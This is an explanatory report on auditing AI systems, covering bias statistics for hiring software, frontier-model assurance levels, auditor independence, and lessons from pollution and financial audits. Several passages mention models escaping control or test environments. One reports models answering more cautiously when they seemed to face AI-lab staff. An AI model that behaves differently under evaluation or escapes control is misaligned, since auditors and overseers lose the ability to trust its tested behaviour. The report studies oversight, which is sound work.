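| | Applicants | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| Women | 300 | 66 | 22% |

The women's rate is 0.73 of the men's (22 ÷ 30). Under the four-fifths rule, a long-standing American rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is a warning sign of discrimination, so this result warrants a closer look.

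The two rates differ by 8 percentage points. To judge how much of this difference could be due to chance, the auditor calculates its standard error, √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 400 + 0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 300), which is about 3.3 points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of about 1.5 to 14.5 points. Since the interval excludes zero, chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

The data are less conclusive about the four-fifths rule. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.57 to 0.95, so the software's long-run ratio could be above 0.80. If the software had advanced six more women, the ratio in this sample would have been exactly 0.80. The auditor can report with some confidence that the software advanced women less often, but not that its ratio would stay below 0.80.

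Nor do these figures reveal the cause. Suppose the applications were for two jobs:

| Job | Men advanced | Women advanced |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 108 of 300 (36%) | 45 of 125 (36%) |
| Marketing | 12 of 100 (12%) | 21 of 175 (12%) |
| Both | 120 of 400 (30%) | 66 of 300 (22%) |

Within each job, the software advanced men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arose because a larger share of the women applied for the job that was harder to get. In other data, equal overall rates might hide a large gap within each job. The commission should therefore give the auditor the right to see results for each job, not only the vendor's totals.

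Even a gap within one job would not prove that the software broke the law. The men may have had more of the required experience, or the model may have reproduced an employer's past prejudice. The auditor would need the applications, the training data and probably some interviews with recruiters to distinguish between these explanations. A court might also ask whether the selection criteria were necessary for the job, a legal question that the auditor cannot settle by calculating ratios.

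Retraining can invalidate the result. If the 700 applications arrived over 35 days and the vendor retrained the model daily, each version judged only about 20 people, far too few to test separately. By the time the auditor reports, all 35 versions are out of use, and the current one may have a smaller or larger gap. Setting aside a fixed set of old applications and running every new version on it before release partly solves this. The vendor must keep that set out of the training data, because a model can do well on examples it was trained on and still treat new applicants badly.

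### When to audit, and how long the result lasts

The Institute for Future Initiatives divides a service's life into new development, later changes, operation and disposal. External auditors of IT systems usually start after release, when they can examine the real product. But by then the service may already have harmed people, and Verma and colleagues warn that the harm can spread while the company works on a remedy. The institute suggests that auditors should sometimes look back as far as the planning stage, because the decision to build the service may have been a mistake.

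An audit before release can prevent harm, but auditors cannot yet study real applicants or see whether recruiters will question the software's advice or simply follow it. For the screening service, it is probably best to run a test on old applications before release and a second audit after a few months of use. An audit of the controls can follow the usual yearly cycle, since management rules tend to change more slowly than models.

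Clients can also pay for regular retesting. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new offering from the American accountants' institute and the firm AIUC that combines a SOC 2 examination with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she has an interest in promoting them. Quarterly tests are clearly better than yearly ones, but a model retrained daily goes through about 90 versions between tests. The contract should therefore also list changes that immediately invalidate the audit, such as a new base model or a different cut-off score.

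### The auditor and the other parties

The auditor needs to understand auditing, AI, employment law and how employers hire. The Institute for Future Initiatives doubts that one person could know all of this and expects teams to do the work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, sets a stricter standard. Interviewed by Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he argues that the audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit that role's work. A small vendor could hardly afford this, but it could appoint one lead auditor and bring in specialists for a few days each.

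The auditor must also be independent of the company, which is difficult when that company pays the fee. If a rejected applicant sues over discrimination that the auditor missed, the auditor may have to share the cost, and few firms will accept that risk for a small fee. The study suggests considering liability exemptions or insurance for auditors. Insurance seems the better choice, because a full exemption would give the auditor less reason to be careful.

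An employer that commissions an audit of hiring software it has bought needs help from the vendor, the AI company and perhaps a recruitment agency that supplied training data. None has to cooperate unless a contract requires it, and their agreement is much easier to obtain before the purchase than after a complaint. The employer should ask for logs that record which version was used to assess each applicant, permission to rerun old applications, interviews with the vendor's developers, and notice of any change to the base model. The vendor will need similar promises from its own suppliers.

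### Auditing a frontier developer

A single employer has almost no leverage over the AI company, so someone else would have to audit that company on behalf of everyone who relies on its models. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out how this might work. Their proposal does not cover companies that only build on other firms' models, but they argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. Several of the contributors work for organisations that test frontier models and could gain from more auditing.

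The proposal covers four categories of risk. Misuse is deliberate harm by users, such as a cyberattack. Unintended behaviour includes a model deleting important files by mistake or escaping human control. Information security covers the theft of models or of users' data. "Emergent social phenomena" are harms that develop between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. According to Brundage and colleagues, the Californian and New York laws on frontier AI leave this last category out, so an auditor who checked only for compliance with those laws could miss it.

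They want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one model can give a false impression of the rest. The auditor may test the safest product while a riskier model runs only inside the company. The company may change a filter or connect a new tool after the audit, which can make the same model more dangerous. A model that is safe in a chat window may cause harm as part of an agent that takes many steps on its own. And a company may protect its public product well but guard the model's weights poorly, so a thief could run the model without any safeguards.

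To avoid these mistakes, the auditor looks at the company's models and software, its computing hardware and its governance. The hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing power. If the company cannot account for some of its computing time, it may have trained a model without telling the auditor.

Auditors can have three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box access also shows them some of the model's inner workings, and white-box access shows them all of these, including the weights. Auditors may also need a version without safeguards, to see what the model could do if the safeguards failed. Companies worry about leaks, but firms planning a merger already let small teams inspect secret documents in closed "clean rooms". Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried out a technical equivalent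 that protects both the company's model and the tester's questions, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Chiodo told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that giving them a million documents has the same effect as giving them none. An engineer can explain in ten minutes which of those documents influenced a decision. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal, as financial auditors do.

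They recommend checking each part of a company as often as it tends to change, because AI systems change frequently. Auditors would review governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review them again after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated tools to monitor the models' behaviour continuously. They would state the conditions on which each conclusion depends, and the conclusion would lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The screening vendor could adopt the same practice on a smaller scale.

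### Four levels of assurance

An assurance level describes how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels don't measure safety, so an audit with a high AAL could still find that a company's safeguards are poor.

An AAL-1 (limited assurance) audit covers one system and usually takes a few weeks. The auditor has black-box access to several versions, can switch some safeguards on and off, and sees limited internal information. For everything else, the auditor largely relies on the company's own statements. A reader can conclude from a favourable report that standard tests revealed no glaring problem in that system, but not that the company follows its own policies or that the model lacks dangerous abilities that a more skilled tester could bring out.

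An AAL-2 (moderate assurance) audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence the auditor gathers directly. The auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, reads records of decisions, and checks that the audited model is the one customers use. Readers of a favourable report can conclude that the company did what it claimed in the areas the auditor sampled. The audit gives some protection against carelessness and companies that publish only their best results, but it assumes that the samples are typical and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor.

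AAL-3 (high assurance) requires a multi-year engagement, white-box access and the authority to examine anything in the company. Auditors monitor the systems continuously and review major decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company must pay them. A reader can conclude that the findings are very likely true and that the company has not hidden a major training run. A company that tampered with the monitoring itself might still avoid detection.

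AAL-4, very high assurance, is meant to give results that a reader can rely on without trusting the company at all, even if a company or state is determined to cheat. Several independently chosen teams make unannounced inspections, test hardware for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers who disclose hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues envision uses such as checking compliance with an agreement between the United States and China. Someone might still cheat in a way the designers had not foreseen.

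| Level | Estimated cost | What the reader still takes on trust | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | $300,000–$600,000 | Most of what the company states | Already possible |
| AAL-2 | About $1 million or more | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Possibly early 2027 |
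| AAL-4 | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has found an unknown way to cheat | Possibly late 2027 |

The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the top two levels assume that large investments begin soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. These goals are modest because neither level offers much protection against deliberate deception. Until audits reach AAL-3, outsiders will probably depend on whistleblowers to find out if a company has lied to its auditor.

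### What level practice has reached

Brundage and colleagues rated the best auditing practice as of December 2025 at AAL-1. Their examples of early audits at that level include one in which the testing organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Most other outside evaluators had only the access that any customer could buy.

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were expanding their work with outside evaluators. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed giving outside evaluators access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams, which would go well beyond AAL-1. METR also investigated an incident at OpenAI, which is different from auditing the company. It is unclear whether any developer completed an AAL-2 audit during the year, so AAL-1 is still the safest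 description of current practice.

Outside testing is not always auditing. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, notes that developers sometimes bring in outsiders to add expertise or capacity during busy periods of testing. This work can make a model safer, but it is less about checking the company's safety claims, so a customer should not treat it as an independent opinion.

The next step may come from the White House accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that in early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. The auditors have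 no deadline for finishing their work.

The companies have until the end of January 2027 to set minimum internal standards for their safety controls, a month after they hire the auditors. An auditor who started at once might have no finished standards to check the controls against. Desai points out that the accord does not define who may carry out the assessments, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. A company that hires an auditor in December could still never go beyond AAL-1.

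### What makes audits hard

Auditors of AI services lack an agreed standard. The Institute for Future Initiatives found no standard procedures in September 2023, which left auditors to design their own. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) still described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and in September 2026 Krywko reported that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Some progress has been made, including AEF-1, a first set of standards for how evaluators of frontier AI should work. But standards are hard to write for tests that may not work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

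A model may also behave differently during an audit. In August 2026 researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave frontier models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when they took the person for an employee of an AI lab. Older models sometimes revealed in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, while newer ones no longer did. Chiodo suggests sampling a model's behaviour when it does not expect a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such sampling does not help to anticipate new problems. Auditors probably need both methods, since they can use tests to look for dangers that have not yet occurred and samples from real use to confirm what the tests found.

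Subcontracting can also make labels hard to audit. If the vendor's labelling contractor passed some of the work to another firm, the auditor may have no contract with either firm and no way to see how they chose the labels. According to the study, it may also be unclear who should pay to audit them. Records are often poor too. Verma and colleagues note that many developers regard documenting their data as optional and time-consuming, and that data from outside suppliers can contain careless or inaccurate labels. An auditor who cannot trace the labels to their source can still have experts relabel a random sample and count the disagreements.

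Most AI software also uses code libraries that outsiders wrote and published. Auditing every library would be impractical, and the people who maintain them have no obligation to help the auditor. A reasonable compromise is to record which version of each library the service uses, check those versions for known faults, and test whether the complete system produces the right results. The audit report should state that the auditor did not examine the libraries themselves.

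Few people have the skills to audit AI services, and many of them work for AI companies or own shares in them. Low demand for voluntary audits also means there is less work to attract newcomers. The Institute for Future Initiatives recommends training more auditors and creating new qualifications, but that will take years. In the meantime, clients may have to choose between a narrow audit by experts and a broad one by people who understand only part of the system. The narrow audit is safer, as long as the report makes its limits obvious.

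The public may expect more than any auditor can deliver. The study gives the example of people who expect an audit to prove that recruitment software is always right or completely unbiased. The auditor can confirm only that certain measurements fell within limits set in advance. Financial auditors have long had the same problem, because many people believe that an audit guarantees there was no fraud.

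Careful wording can narrow this gap. A report that the screening software "passed a fairness audit" would mislead almost everyone. A better report would state that the software advanced 30% of men and 22% of women between 1 March and 4 April, and that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. It would also state that the auditor did not establish the cause and that the figures do not apply to any version released since.

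## Keeping auditors independent and competent

In most voluntary audits, the company being audited chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as the auditee-pays model. The recruitment vendor can therefore give next year's work to a firm that is willing to write simply that the software "passed a fairness audit".

### How the client can influence the result

A vendor can ask several firms how they would test its software and hire the one whose method is most likely to give a favorable result. This can happen even when every firm is honest, because each can sincerely prefer a different definition of fairness.

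An auditor who hopes for repeat business has a reason to soften bad findings. Some evidence comes from credit ratings, where the company that issues debt often pays for the rating. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison by Strobl and Xia of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by issuers plausibly had more business at stake.

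The client can also exclude awkward questions from the contract. HireVue sells software for assessing job candidates. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) mentions criticism that the company promoted a narrow focus on fairness and diverted attention from harder questions, such as whether its product was valid. The paper also uses an audit of HireVue by the consultancy ORCAA to show how a company can distort a consultant's work by controlling its publication. Even a sound result can mislead if the company advertises it widely enough. Clearview AI claimed that its face recognition was 100% accurate across all demographic groups, but accuracy has no bearing on whether the company obtained its photographs lawfully.

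Competition for clients does less damage in markets where changing auditors is hard. FindLaw's *The Enron Collapse and Auditor Independence* points out that large listed companies cannot easily replace their financial auditor, because a change worries investors and the new firm has to learn the accounts. These companies therefore have some reason to listen to bad news. A recruitment vendor that drops its bias auditor has less to fear, since few customers would know who did last year's audit.

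### The pollution experiment in Gujarat

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested whether changing the terms auditors worked under would make them more honest. In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting plants to submit yearly audits by outside firms, which the plants hired and paid. As safeguards, audit teams had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit a plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) per audit, while an honest audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

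The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and included all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 plants for new audit terms and left 240 on the old ones. Under the new terms, they assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

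Near the end of the second year, the researchers also back-checked some plants on the old terms without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for suspended particles, an air pollutant, but 59% of the back-checks were above it. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-checks. The auditors seem to have made up figures that were low enough to pass but not so low that they attracted attention.

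Across all pollutants, auditors on the old terms falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Better auditors do not explain the improvement, because firms that worked on both sets of terms at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new terms.

Plants on the new terms responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's, a reduction that J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts at 28%. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings,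 the reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had reasons to believe the extreme readings were genuine.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once.

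The experiment cannot show how much each part of the package contributed, because the plants on the new terms received all of it. Accuracy pay probably had its own effect, since auditors reported sharply higher pollution when it began. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if there were no back-checks, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they were not randomly assigned.

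Gujarat nevertheless adopted only part of the package. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors at random and plants have paid a fixed fee. But according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the state had not introduced on-site back-checks four years later. 3ie, which funded the research, suggests the reason may be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors.

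### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, the auditor and the back-checker measured the same pollutants at the same place with the same technology, and the law set a numerical limit. Some AI audits come close to these conditions. If the recruitment vendor keeps the version it used and the 700 applications from the earlier example, a second auditor can rerun them and should again find that the software advanced 30% of men and 22% of women. Bias audits of hiring software would therefore be a good place to try the full set of measures. A fund could collect a levy from vendors, assign and pay the auditors, and have a university repeat one audit in five.

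Safety audits of frontier developers are harder to back-check because two competent teams may honestly disagree about how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor whose pay depended on agreeing with a second team might leave out an unusual finding that the second team was unlikely to make. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by Rahman, in which whoever hires a monitor secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. An overseer of AI auditors could give several of them a model with a hidden harmful behaviour, or a set of records with one approval missing, and count how many find the fault.

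Random back-checks also work less well when auditors have few clients. If an overseer repeats one audit in five, an auditor with 15 clients has a 96% chance of having at least one audit repeated, but an auditor with two clients has only a 36% chance. With so few frontier developers, the overseer would probably have to check every audit. Random assignment is also less practical, because only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, whereas Gujarat had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year.

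Better audits reduced pollution only because the regulator was willing to punish the worst plants. An accurate audit of an AI company may change little if nobody has the power to act on it.

### Enron and the overseer of auditors

The United States already had an overseer of financial auditors when Enron, its seventh-largest company, collapsed in December 2001. Six weeks earlier, Enron had announced a $1 billion correction to accounts that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had approved. Andersen had earned about $50 million from Enron in 2000, about half of it for consulting. Objecting to the accounts would have put both its auditing and consulting fees at risk.

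The Public Oversight Board, which oversaw auditors, was created in 1977. The SEC Historical Society's *Auditing the Auditors* explains that the accounting profession largely funded the board, that it had no legal authority, and that firms cooperated voluntarily. The firms also reviewed one another's work. All five of the largest accounting firms had audited companies with serious accounting failures since 1997, so the problem went well beyond Andersen.

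In July 2002, after an even larger fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation that the SEC supervises. The PCAOB decides who may audit listed companies, inspects their audits and can impose fines. The act also restricted the other services auditors may sell to the companies they audit, but it left the auditee-pays model in place. Three former SEC chairmen had recommended making companies change auditors periodically, but Congress did not require it.

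PCAOB inspectors look for audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the share of inspected audits with this deficiency.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four combined (Deloitte, EY, KPMG, PwC) | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

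Failures are even more common in audits of brokerage firms. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that inspectors found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025. The PCAOB chooses many audits because they look risky, so these rates probably overstate the problem. The PCAOB (2026) also notes in its report on Deloitte that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong. But poor audits were still common more than twenty years after the reform.

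The Big Four's improvement in 2025 may also be smaller than it looks. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), George Kramer, who was a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years, calculates that earlier trends would have produced a rate of 14–17%, not 8%. The SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. Kramer suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings, but admits that he is speculating, because the process is confidential. EY, whose rate fell from 28% to 5% in a year, credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

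The PCAOB has also proposed dropping its own requirement that the largest firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard in November 2026, and the standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

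An overseer of AI auditors would be vulnerable to the same pressure, because whoever appoints its board and sets its budget can weaken it without changing the law. It should publish its inspection results every year, as the PCAOB does, so that outsiders like Kramer can notice changes.

### Proposals for overseeing AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. This non-profit body would need the government's final approval for its standards and could punish bad auditors, for example by withdrawing their accreditation. Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor is competent and independent. They suggest several tiers of accreditation, with endorsements for specialities, so a firm might qualify to test hiring software for bias but not to assess the risk of biological weapons.

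Accreditation alone would be a weak remedy for the auditee-pays problem. Gujarat's auditors were certified and still made up readings, because a certificate shows only that someone can do the work. Besides accreditation, Brundage and colleagues want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contract terms that prevent companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies in either direction, since an auditor who hopes to work for a developer may be as lenient as one who hopes for another contract.

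Some legislators favour licensed independent verification organisations, which are private auditors that a government approves to check AI companies. Licensing can keep out unqualified firms, but companies could still look for the most lenient licensed auditor. Auditors also need agreed standards. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all audit schemes in other industries have specific standards, such as the federal standard for organic food. A standards board could write them for AI audits, and its members should include people who neither build models nor sell audits.

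Researchers, journalists and campaign groups avoid the fee problem because the company is not their client. Their work can also improve official tests. For years, the US standards institute NIST tested face recognition systems without measuring differences between demographic groups. Gender Shades, an outside audit by the Algorithmic Justice League, helped change that. As Raji and colleagues recount, NIST then found that face recognition could misidentify Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

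Researchers and civil society groups usually have little access to a company's data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers access to data from the largest online platforms, but *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) found no equivalent in the AI Act. The paper calls for researchers and civil society to have access to models and data for at least high-risk systems, such as recruitment software. Voluntary access is a poor substitute because a company can withdraw it. Twitter, for example, became the most studied social network because researchers could freely collect its data, but that access has since ended.

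Outside testers also need legal protection. A researcher who sends the screening software hundreds of invented applications may break the vendor's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues propose safe harbours, which would protect good-faith testing if the tester follows established practice. For hiring software, the conditions could include using only invented applicants and telling the vendor about any security hole before publishing it.

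| Proposal | Problem it addresses | Problem it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor of auditors | Careless or dishonest audits | Politicians can weaken the overseer |
| Accreditation or licensing | Auditors who lack the skills | Skilled auditors may still want to please the client |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors who hope for a job at the developer | Auditors may still hope for another contract |
| Standards board | Auditors who all use different tests | The agreed test may measure the wrong thing |
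| Random assignment and central payment | Companies that shop for a lenient auditor | There may be too few auditors to choose from |
| Access and protection for researchers | Questions that no company would pay an auditor to ask | Outsiders may still see few internal records |

### What governments have enacted

Illinois has gone furthest in the United States. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the state's requirement that large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reports that the act has rules on the auditor's independence, experience and access to materials. According to *AI Regulatory Compliance in 2026* (Rieben, 2026), the audits start in 2028, a year after most of the act takes effect.

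The developer still hires the auditor, so Illinois has kept the auditee-pays model. The audit is also limited to checking whether the developer complies with its own safety framework, as *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains. A developer with a vague framework could therefore pass more easily than one that made precise promises.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require independent audits, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). But California's governor signed two more bills on 9 September 2026. CIO Dive reports that SB 813 sets out how verification organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, while AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes these organisations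 as auditors whose expertise a state agency has recognised. That version also set up a commission on AI standards and safety, and it covered audits under any applicable state law, so the audits could have included recruitment software as well as frontier models.

Other American governments are still considering what to do. The Virginia General Assembly (2026) ordered a study of verification organisations, due by 1 November 2026. A bill before the New York State Assembly (2026), introduced and sent to a committee in July, would have third parties verify that frontier developers comply with the state's rules. At the federal level, the draft Great American AI Act would have the government license and oversee verification organisations, which the developers would hire. The White House accord also leaves companies to hire their own auditors.

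### Objections to licensing and oversight

Strict entry requirements could leave the market to a few firms. In financial auditing, the Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. Licences limited to narrow fields would make it easier for small teams to enter. But having more auditors does not guarantee better audits, since the smaller firms BDO and Grant Thornton had much higher deficiency rates than the Big Four. An overseer should therefore admit small firms but inspect their first few audits.

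Audits may also become box-ticking exercises. Raji and colleagues give the example of social and environmental audits of companies, which can end in a certificate that means little because the criteria are vague. With precise criteria, companies may do only what the criteria require. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to choose their own measures and widen the audit when they find a problem. That freedom also makes it easier for a lenient auditor to avoid difficult questions, so it is safer if the company does not choose the auditor.

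Small providers may object to the cost. The fee in the Gujarat experiment was almost twice what plants had been paying, but the earlier audits were cheap partly because auditors skipped the work. Gujarat exempts some small polluters, such as certain dye makers that discharge less than about 25,000 litres of wastewater a day. A similar threshold for recruitment software should depend on the number of applicants screened, because a vendor with 20 employees might screen a million people.

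Many of the people who could audit frontier developers have worked for them. A long cooling-off period would make auditors more independent but also harder to find. A reasonable compromise would let former employees audit any developer except their old employer, as long as they disclose any shares they own. Overseers need the same rule. Kramer notes that the PCAOB's chair and the SEC's chief accountant both came from EY, and asks whether they stayed out of decisions about EY's inspection results. Universities that do not sell audits may be the best choice for back-checks. The engineering colleges that did the back-checks in Gujarat could not audit the plants in the study, so they had no clients there to lose.

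### When the auditor gets it wrong

Auditors can face lawsuits for testing a system at all or for testing it badly. A safe harbour should protect auditors from developers' lawsuits over responsible tests, but it should not protect auditors who carelessly miss obvious faults. Brundage and colleagues warn that legal protection for auditors must not create a "liability gap".

Unlimited liability could drive auditors out of the market. Suppose an auditor charges $300,000 for a basic audit of a frontier model and has a 1% chance of missing a fault that leads to a $100 million judgment. The expected loss is $1 million, more than three times the fee. If the law limited damages to ten times the fee, or $3 million, the expected loss would fall to $30,000, which the auditor could probably insure. The limit should not apply to fraud or recklessness, because an auditor who invents results should not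 be able to treat the damages as a business expense.

Arthur Andersen's collapse is a reason to avoid penalties that destroy a whole firm. In 2002 a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by shredding documents about its Enron audit. The firm, which had 85,000 employees, had to give up its licences to audit in the United States and closed within months. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the verdict three years later, but by then companies had one fewer large auditor to choose from. Losing a leading AI auditor could be even more disruptive, so an overseer should be able to fine a firm or ban the individuals responsible without shutting the firm down.

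A limit on the auditor's liability should not reduce what injured people can recover. A rejected applicant has no contract with the auditor and would probably find it hard to sue. The vendor and the employer should therefore remain fully liable for unlawful discrimination, even after a favourable audit. Otherwise, a company could pay for a lenient audit and use it as a defence in court.

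## Deciding what public bodies should do themselves

A rejected applicant who wants to hold the vendor liable needs a court or a government agency, because a private auditor cannot order anyone to pay damages. Auditors also need government enforcement to be effective. In Gujarat, honest audits reduced pollution because the regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. Governments therefore cannot hand over all oversight to private auditors, but they can choose how much of it to do with their own staff.

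### The public tasks

| Task | Recruitment screening | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Set duties | Decide which tools need a bias test and how to calculate the result | Decide which dangers a developer must assess and what it must publish |
| Receive reports | Take complaints from applicants and insiders | Take reports of serious incidents and of dangerous models |
| Compel access | Obtain the vendor's logs and the employer's hiring records | Obtain models, internal test results and interviews with staff |
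| Test | Rerun a sample of old applications | Try to extract dangerous help from a model without safeguards |
| Approve auditors | Register firms that can carry out bias audits | Accredit the few teams able to examine a frontier model |
| Investigate | Find out why the software rejected older applicants | Reconstruct how a model escaped a test environment |
| Penalise | Fine the employer or stop it using the software | Fine the developer or restrict the model |

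The state has to keep the powers to compel access and impose penalties, because both override a company's legal rights. It can share the other tasks. Industry groups can draft technical standards, private firms can run tests, and a neutral body can collect reports, as NASA does for aviation. But an agency that outsources all testing may lose the ability to tell a good test from a bad one. It would then have to approve auditors and set duties largely on the advice of the industry it oversees.

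Doing everything in-house has its own problems. Agencies hire slowly and usually pay less than AI companies, and a backlog at the only permitted tester could hold up every release in the country.

### Three steps for choosing the auditor

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) looks at how nine existing regimes divide this work. The regimes cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, the accounts of listed companies, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The online platform rules are European, and the rest are American.

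An audit in any of these regimes involves developing a method, collecting evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies take a large part in all three. For radio devices, private firms collect and judge the evidence, and the public body checks only whether those firms do their work properly.

The logic that Stein and colleagues derived from these cases starts with how critical the audit is. An audit is more critical if the product could badly harm outsiders, if experts are unsure how large the risk is, if the company's claims are expensive to verify, or if the auditor will see sensitive information. A highly critical audit should go to a public body or an auditor it appoints. The company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risk well and a standard test exists.

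The next step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work, or could acquire them efficiently. Private firms have the advantage when thousands of companies need audits and the auditors don't need secret information. When only a few companies need audits, a public body can do them all itself.

Stein and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. They assumed that two AI developers each had 25% of the market and four each had 12.5%, which gives 2 × 25² + 4 × 12.5², or 1,875. American nuclear power scores 1,500, and an industry of 100 equal firms would score 100.

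The last step is to match the audit to a type of auditor. Public bodies are independent and can obtain legal mandates and security clearances, but they adapt slowly. Firms that a public body appoints offer specialist skills and have a reason to do good work, since the public body decides whether to hire them again. Firms that the company selects are the most flexible but have a reason to be lenient. The company's internal auditors know the product best but serve the company's interests.

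Stein and colleagues scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on the four parts of criticality, as well as on market concentration, scarcity of skills and public attention. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.7, aviation 2.4, and accounting and radio devices 1.4 each. The risks of advanced AI were so uncertain that its score ranged from 1.7, below power grid cybersecurity, to 2.9, above nuclear cybersecurity. A government therefore has to form its own view of the danger before it can learn much from the method.

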